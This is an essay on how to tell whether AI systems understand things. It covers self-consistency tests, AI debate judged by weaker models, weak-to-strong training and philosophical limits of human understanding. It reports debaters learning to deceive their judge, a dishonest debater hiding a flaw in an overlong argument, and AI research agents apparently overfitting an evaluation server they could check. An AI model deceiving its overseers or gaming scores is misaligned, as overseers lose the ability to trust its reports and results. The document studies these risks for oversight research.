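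Newer models still contradict themselves, though how consistent they look depends a lot on which questions you compare. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) tested 15 of them. One model answered 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions, and on 48 of those its answers would have let a bettor make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the amount staked. That profit is small, but too large to come from rounding. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested did extremely well on two simple checks of the probabilities they gave to the outcomes of a single event.

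In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) give the clearest recent evidence that making forecasts more consistent can make them less accurate. They took contradictory forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news reports, and compared several ways of correcting them. A language model not trained for the task removed every contradiction they measured but made the Brier score 4% worse. Their own method, which used a model trained to read the reasons behind each forecast, left some contradictions in place but improved the score by 9.3%. Without those reasons, the improvement was only 2.7%. The forecasts improved most when the method could judge which of the conflicting answers had better support, which is hard to do from the numbers alone.

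Training a model to be more accurate may also make it more consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model contradicted itself less after researchers trained it to predict outcomes more accurately, even though they hadn't trained it to be consistent.

A contradiction therefore proves that something a system said is false, but agreement among its answers is at best weak evidence that they are right. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) goes further and defines understanding in terms of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. Paleka and colleagues expect that a system without a consistent model of the world would find it hard to pass many different checks, which gives the idea some support. But a chess endgame table never contradicts itself, and it doesn't understand why any move wins.

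### Debate before a weaker judge

A consistency check uses only the system's own answers. In a *debate*, a second system looks for mistakes in them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person or weaker model decides which is right. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. For example, an auditor can't read every invoice in a large company, but she can check a particular one if a debater says it appears twice.

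Debate works best when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges could see that the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one. Weaker language models acting as judges answered 76% and 48% correctly.

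But these debates may have helped mainly by letting the judges see the relevant passages. It's a harder test if the judge has the same information as the debaters and is just worse at using it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks like this. Debate gave better results than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. But debate helped only a little or not at all compared with letting the judge answer alone.

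Debate may become more useful as debaters practice. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became more accurate as the debaters learned to win more often. Judges didn't benefit in the same way when researchers trained consultants, which argue without an opponent, to be more persuasive. This would make sense if an opponent forces a debater to rely on arguments that survive criticism.

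### People who started out wrong

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could change people's minds. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. About half of the human judges started with a false belief about the general subject, for instance that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Each judge chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

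| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small model | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who talked to a single consultant instead didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate did help people, but their accuracy afterwards, 57.6%, was not much better than chance. The published percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right answers before the debate and 53 after. If the group was that size, guessing would produce at least 53 right answers about 9% of the time. The improvement is statistically significant mainly because the judges started below 50%.

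The title's contrast between people and AI models is also too strong. The larger models in the table were already right most of the time, so they had much less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed the models to start from true or false beliefs, as the people did, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 still didn't improve. Debate appears to help some AI judges and harm others, and the small open models did particularly badly.

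Asking several people helped more than asking one. When the researchers combined each group's judgments in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussing the debate gave people no further benefit. Among AI judges that were all copies of one model, discussion could do harm, because a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than a judge who alone had the wrong one (17.7%). Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

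### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why the results vary so much. In the experiments, a strong model solved programming tasks or visual logic puzzles and defended its answer. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right.

Adding the critic helped the judge in three of the five model pairs tested, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights spotting right and wrong answers equally. The gain came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In one of these pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%.

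In the three successful pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to repeat its objections instead of checking them. With only five pairs, this explanation is plausible but not established. It is also hard to use when it matters most, because you need problems with known answers to tell whether the critic is better than the judge.

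Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The format may matter more for the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse.

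The debaters could also learn to win by exploiting the judge. Carro and colleagues describe 2026 experiments in which a weaker judge's verdicts served as the training signal. In one, the debaters improved at mathematics but also learned to deceive the judge. In another, debate training led to less of this cheating than a standard method that also used an AI judge.

A more basic problem is that a dishonest debater could give an argument so long that its opponent is sure it contains a mistake but can't find it. The overseer is protected only if someone can point to the mistake. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that should reduce the risk of this happening.

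Debate tests whether an answer is true only indirectly, through what persuades a judge. It provides little evidence about whether the debaters understand the subject, since a debater can win by quoting the right passage. Carro and colleagues did test whether the judges had understood something. After a debate on one question, they asked some of the judges a different question about the same subject. Those judges were right 58.4% of the time, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from guessing.

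### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

In a debate, the overseer judges one answer at a time. Developers also use people's judgments to train AI systems, and they want a system to learn what people meant to teach it without copying their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model in place of the human overseer.

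They trained a small model on correct answers, had it answer new questions, and trained a much stronger model on its answers, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Then they calculated how much of the difference between the weak and strong models they had recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

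The *student* is the strong model trained on the weak supervisor's answers, and the *ceiling* is the strong model trained on correct ones. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the gap recovered is 0.5. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1.

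A student can do better than its teacher when the teacher's mistakes are random. If a teacher marks sums and gets one in five wrong at random, a student who already has some idea of addition will find that ordinary addition fits most of the marks, and that no other simple rule fits better. But if the teacher goes wrong on every sum above 50, the student can easily learn that mistake too.

The results depended heavily on the task. With a supervisor at about the level of the much older model GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 sets of language questions. Burns and colleagues then rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident answers when they differed from its supervisor's. With their weakest supervisor and strongest student, this raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the share was close to zero with the weakest supervisors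 and above 40% when the two models were close in size. On the task closest to how developers train real chatbots, predicting which of several chatbot replies people would prefer, the share was only about 10%.

The students did copy some mistakes. On the chatbot task, when the supervisor was much weaker, the student often improved at first and then got worse before it had seen every training example once. Stopping training at the best moment would have helped, but finding that moment requires the correct answers.

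### Why it may not work for superhuman systems

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real overseers may do worse than this. One is that GPT-4 had learned from human writing that contains many examples of people doing these tasks well, so the weak supervisor only had to bring out an ability it already had. Human writing has no such examples for tasks that are beyond people, so superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out.

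The other is that a future system will probably be very good at predicting people. GPT-4's training did little to reward predicting the mistakes of a small language model like its supervisor, so those mistakes would have been hard for it to imitate. A system that predicts people well could more easily imitate its human overseers, including their mistakes, as the human simulator does in the diamond example.

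Researchers can't measure the share of the gap recovered for a system that is superhuman at a task people can't check, because the ceiling and the test both require correct answers. They can only look at how the method behaves as the gap between supervisor and student grows. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) did this with image classifiers and found that the share recovered fell steadily as the supervisor got further behind. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues mathematically that the supervisor's errors, and training the student on them for too long, are among the main limits on the student.

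In a 2026 experiment, Claude improved the method more than human researchers did. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on it and recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. The agents could check their scores on an evaluation server as they worked, so they may have found methods that suited this particular test. In its technical report, Anthropic says the main difficulty is now designing measures that such agents can improve without overfitting, which means overseers also have to tell real progress from a high score.

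Weak-to-strong training mostly tests for knowledge, in roughly the sense of the extractor. If the student gives right answers that its supervisor couldn't have given, the ability must have come from the student. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) supports this reading, since only models with strong earlier training in a subject learned well from poor supervision. Qwen models succeeded in mathematics and science but failed on graph problems.

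The same study also examined whether the written reasoning behind correct answers supported them. In mathematics, it did so much less often for a Llama model, which learned poorly from weak supervision, than for the Qwen models. Scoring only the answers would hide this difference, which is the part most relevant to understanding.

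## Whether anything is beyond human grasp in principle

When people fail to learn something from a machine, the failure looks the same whether the lesson was bad or the idea is beyond human understanding. Experiments may never fully separate these two explanations, so philosophers have tried to show by argument that human understanding must have limits, or that it can't have any.

### What rats can't learn

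A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not one in which the right turns come at junctions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, says that no amount of training helps, because rats lack the concept of a prime number. He thinks humans must have blind spots of the same kind. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An animal's biology equips it to learn some things and, in doing so, stops it from learning others.
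2. Humans are animals.
3. So human biology stops people from learning some things.
4. Some of those things are probably true explanations of how the world works.

Chomsky supports the first step by comparing minds with bodies. The genes that give us arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings. He calls a question a *problem* if people could in principle answer it and a *mystery* if they couldn't. A mystery for one species, he adds, may be easy for another. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can't match unaided. In *Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor uses the term *epistemic boundedness* for a similar idea, the thesis that constraints from within the mind limit the kinds of problems people can solve.

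The first step generalises from animals that have no writing, mathematics or instruments, which may be what makes the difference. People can fly without growing wings, and Chomsky himself grants that instruments sometimes let us do what ants and bees do. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, rejects the inference from biology altogether. The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because the things people can't learn might not include any explanations. The argument makes human limits plausible but doesn't identify any.

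### A limit that more intelligence wouldn't remove

Colin McGinn thinks the mind-body problem is beyond human grasp in principle. In his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, he defined a mind as *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of that theory. He imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. Such a mind might wonder why ice melts, but it could never think of molecules.

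McGinn believes that people cannot understand how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, but argues that we have no way to find that property. Introspection shows us our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. Observing the brain shows us things arranged in space, such as cells, and no arrangement seems to explain why there is any experience at all. He argues that scientists can't infer the property either, because they introduce unobserved things only to explain what they observe, and physical observations need only physical explanations.

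If McGinn is right, greater intelligence wouldn't help. He says our descendants will still be stuck, however large their frontal lobes become, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, a review of McGinn's work in the London Review of Books, Fodor says the conclusion is that either we aren't smart enough or we are smart in the wrong way.

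The same limit might apply to an AI that got its concepts from human writing, however fast it was. McGinn distinguishes *relative* closure, where another kind of mind could solve the problem, from *absolute* closure, where none could. Arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, and suggests that a mind able to solve that problem might have to think about brains the way we think about numbers. So an AI may also be unable to understand something that is closed to humans.

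### People as universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues that people can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we have long done with pencil and paper. If they lack something else, he says, the claim amounts to saying that the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

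The first half of this reply relies on the *universality* of computation. Even a very simple computer can run any program that a more powerful one can, given enough memory and time. Deutsch says in an essay published by the Oxford Martin School that this universality follows from the known laws of physics. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he adds that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

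The second half of Deutsch's argument is much weaker. Quantum theory can be explained even though chimpanzees can't follow the explanation. Similarly, other beings might explain something to one another that no human could follow, and this would be a limit on humans, not on what can be explained. Deutsch can rule this out only by assuming that humans have no such limit, which is what he set out to show. Chomsky also objects that people could produce endless explanations without producing all of them, just as English has infinitely many sentences but none in Greek.

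### Running a program without understanding it

Searle's man in the Chinese Room follows his instructions perfectly without understanding any Chinese. A person could carry out a neural network's calculations by hand in the same way. Suppose a network uses a trillion weights, once each, to produce a word. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 31,700 years to work out that word, and she would still have no idea why it was right.

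One commenter in the online discussion makes the same point about his childhood. In kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic without knowing why he was doing it, but if he forgot the rules he couldn't have worked them out again. So being able to run every program doesn't mean being able to understand everything programs do.

Deutsch would probably agree, since he distinguishes thinking from following instructions. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him describing science as seeing a problem, guessing at explanations, and then criticising and testing them. The woman doing the multiplications hasn't tried any of this. She could stop calculating and study the network until she found the idea behind it, as researchers did with the one that added numbers by rotation.

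That is a good reply to Searle's example, but it means that universal computation can't settle the question. The answer depends on whether human guesses can reach every explanation, and no theorem shows that they can. Deutsch instead relies on his claim that a limit on human understanding would mean that the world can't be explained.

Extra memory may not be enough either. A notebook can store a thousand facts, but seeing how they fit together may require having many of them in mind at once. A brain implant might make that possible. The same commenter accepts that he could come to understand anything if enough hardware were gradually added to his brain, but he doubts that he could then explain it to his present self. If implants count as tools, there may be very little that humans can't understand. But people who ask whether humans can understand something usually mean humans with their present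 brains.

### True theories that never feel right

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, accuse McGinn of confusing two kinds of limit, either of which can occur without the other. People are *representationally closed* to something if they can never produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically closed* to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively.

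| Do people have a true theory? | Do they have a theory that feels intuitive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The heart pumps blood around the body |
| Yes | No | Quantum superposition |
| No | Yes | Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre |
| No | No | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

In quantum superposition, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody will ever find this intuitive, but physicists can use the equations to predict how particles behave.

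McGinn asks readers to imagine a visible property of the brain that would make consciousness less mysterious, and takes their failure to do so as evidence that no visible property could explain it. Vlerick and Boudry reply that a correct theory of consciousness might leave everyone just as baffled. Their reply is convincing, because the history of science gives little reason to expect true theories to feel right. Vlerick and Boudry claim only that McGinn's argument fails to establish a limit on human minds, not that no limits exist.

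Chomsky's account of gravity fits their distinction, although he draws a gloomier conclusion. Newton thought it absurd that one body could pull on another through empty space. According to Chomsky, later scientists never made this intelligible. They stopped requiring the world itself to make sense to them and settled for theories that made sense. He thinks this lowered science's goals. But if people show understanding by explaining, predicting and solving new problems, Newton's law gave them a great deal of understanding, even though the force seemed absurd.

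An AI's theory may therefore seem bizarre without being closed to humans. A more serious case would be a theory that people could write down but not use, such as a formula with a billion terms. Vlerick and Boudry wouldn't count having such a formula as understanding, since they require a connected set of ideas about the subject. But if length were the only obstacle, the formula would be too long to survey without being closed to humans.

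### Concepts that nobody could translate

Could a machine have concepts entirely unlike ours? In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a *conceptual scheme*, a way of sorting and describing the world, that can't be translated into ours at all. Suppose a stranger makes the same sound whenever it starts to rain. We guess the sound means "rain" because we assume she has noticed the weather and is right about it. If no guess of this kind worked, we would have no reason to think she was speaking at all.

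Similarly, if nothing a neural network did matched anything we recognised, we couldn't tell its concepts from noise. Evidence that a machine understands more than we do has to start from a success we can identify, such as a vaccine that works or a proof of a theorem stated in human terms. This doesn't rule out a machine that shares most of our concepts but has a few we can't translate.

Davidson was doubtful about partial differences too, because it is hard to tell different concepts from different beliefs. To explain KataGo's mistakes with rings, for example, we could say that it has our concept of a living group but false beliefs about rings, or that it has a slightly different concept. We may not be able to tell from its moves alone which description is better.

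Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that reality may include things we can't conceive of, even if we could never recognise a mind that understood them. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond a nine-year-old's. If no other humans existed, one of their philosophers might use reasoning like Davidson's to conclude that nothing was beyond them. The philosopher would be wrong, because these people could never understand general relativity. Nagel's example is persuasive, and it suggests that Davidson's argument limits only what we could have evidence for, not what could exist.

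### Short theorems with enormous proofs

Mathematics offers something more definite. In 1936 the logician Kurt Gödel announced what is now called the *speed-up theorem*. Take a set of axioms and rules S that is strong enough for arithmetic, and a suitably stronger system S′. However fast a computable function f grows, there are theorems of both systems for which

length of shortest proof in S > f(length of shortest proof in S′)

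For example, if f(x) is 10ˣ, some theorem has a proof of x lines in S′ but no proof in S shorter than 10ˣ lines.

We can see how this is possible from a sentence that describes its own proofs:

*This sentence has no proof in S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.*

If the sentence had a proof in S of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, it would be false, and S could prove that it was false by checking the proof. S would then have proved both the sentence and its opposite. So if S contains no contradictions, the sentence is true. S can even prove it by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of it, but any proof in S must itself have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

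Let S′ be S plus the axiom that S contains no contradictions. The reasoning in the last paragraph then becomes a proof in S′ that is short enough to read even with every detail written out.

The philosopher George Boolos published a less artificial example in 1987. It uses a function with three rules:

f(n, 1) = 2

f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2

f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))

Its values soon become enormous.

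| | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| n = 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| n = 3 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| n = 4 | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2…, with 65,536 twos |

Suppose the number 1 has some property, and whenever a number has it, the next number has it too. You can see at once that every number must have the property, including f(5, 5). But in first-order logic, a standard system that can't make general statements about sets of numbers, a proof from these facts that f(5, 5) has the property needs at least as many symbols as the last number in the table. In a stronger logic that can make such statements, the proof takes about a page.

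A mathematician who accepted only the weaker system could therefore never read a proof of this simple fact, and no machine restricted to that system could write one out. But people can adopt a stronger system, and anyone who thinks about the dominoes has in effect already done so. The stronger system will have the same problem with other theorems, which you can show by replacing S with S′ in the self-describing sentence.

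The speed-up theorem shows that no single system of this kind gives a readable proof of everything it can prove. But a proof that is too long to read in one system may be short in another, so the theorem doesn't show that any truth is beyond human grasp. It also doesn't give machines an advantage in principle. They can handle longer proofs than people can, but 10¹⁰⁰ symbols are too many for either. Still, some facts, perhaps including the 549-move chess win, may have no short proof in any system that people would accept.

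A shorter proof may not give anyone more understanding, either. The easiest way to shorten the proof of a theorem is to add the theorem as an axiom, which reduces the proof to one line and explains nothing. People need a reason to accept a new axiom. They have a good reason to accept the axiom that S contains no contradictions, because they already trusted S enough to use it. But if an AI proposed an axiom that shortened thousands of proofs, and nobody could see why it should be true, a proof assistant could confirm what followed from the axiom but not that the axiom was true.

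### What a machine might be unable to explain

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, expects machines to understand things that they can't teach us. His paper *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022) is a reply to Krenn and colleagues, who hold that a machine with real understanding could pass it on to people. Physicists like to say that you don't understand an idea unless you can explain it to a child, but Schwartz thinks a machine teaching us would be more like a person teaching calculus to a cat. He points out that a child has, on an evolutionary scale, the same mental capacity as a Nobel laureate.

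He supports this with a rough size comparison. A cat's brain has about 10 trillion connections and a human's about 100 trillion. Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers in 2022, and such models had been growing about tenfold each year. But we can infer little about which ideas a brain or network can hold from its number of connections.

Schwartz's example from physics is better evidence. Top quarks are unstable particles that physicists identify from what they decay into. The traditional method looks for known signs, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. Neural networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Researchers can extract a few simple measurements from such a network, but the full network always does better than they do alone. Schwartz thinks this remaining advantage is the most important part. He thinks machines may come to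 use concepts that people can never understand, and that these may be more powerful than symmetry, one of the most useful ideas in physics.

The strongest answer begins with the simulations. Physicists wrote them, largely from theories they already had. If x is the data from a collision, the best possible way to separate top quarks from everything else is to rank collisions by this ratio:

P(x | top quark) / P(x | something else)

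Statisticians have known since 1933 that no method using the same data can distinguish two hypotheses better than the ratio of the data's probabilities under each. The physicists' simulation determines both probabilities, but each is a sum over so many possible sequences of events that nobody can calculate it exactly. A well-trained network approximates the ratio. Physicists can therefore say what the network is estimating and why it works, even though they can't do the sum. The part of its success that they can't reduce to simple measurements may consist of a great many small corrections. That would make it too long for people to survey, but not beyond human grasp in principle.

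The comparison with a cat is also misleading because people, unlike cats, can ask what calculus is for and say which step they didn't follow. They can also build instruments and run experiments to test a machine's answers.

This answer deals with Schwartz's example, but not with every case he has in mind. A network trained on real collisions might pick up a pattern that no current theory predicts, and then no simulation would show what the network was estimating. Physicists could measure the pattern, change the conditions and test their guesses, but they might not find the right explanation. Even failing for a long time wouldn't show that they never could. Kepler's ellipses went without a satisfactory explanation for nearly 80 years before Newton published his.
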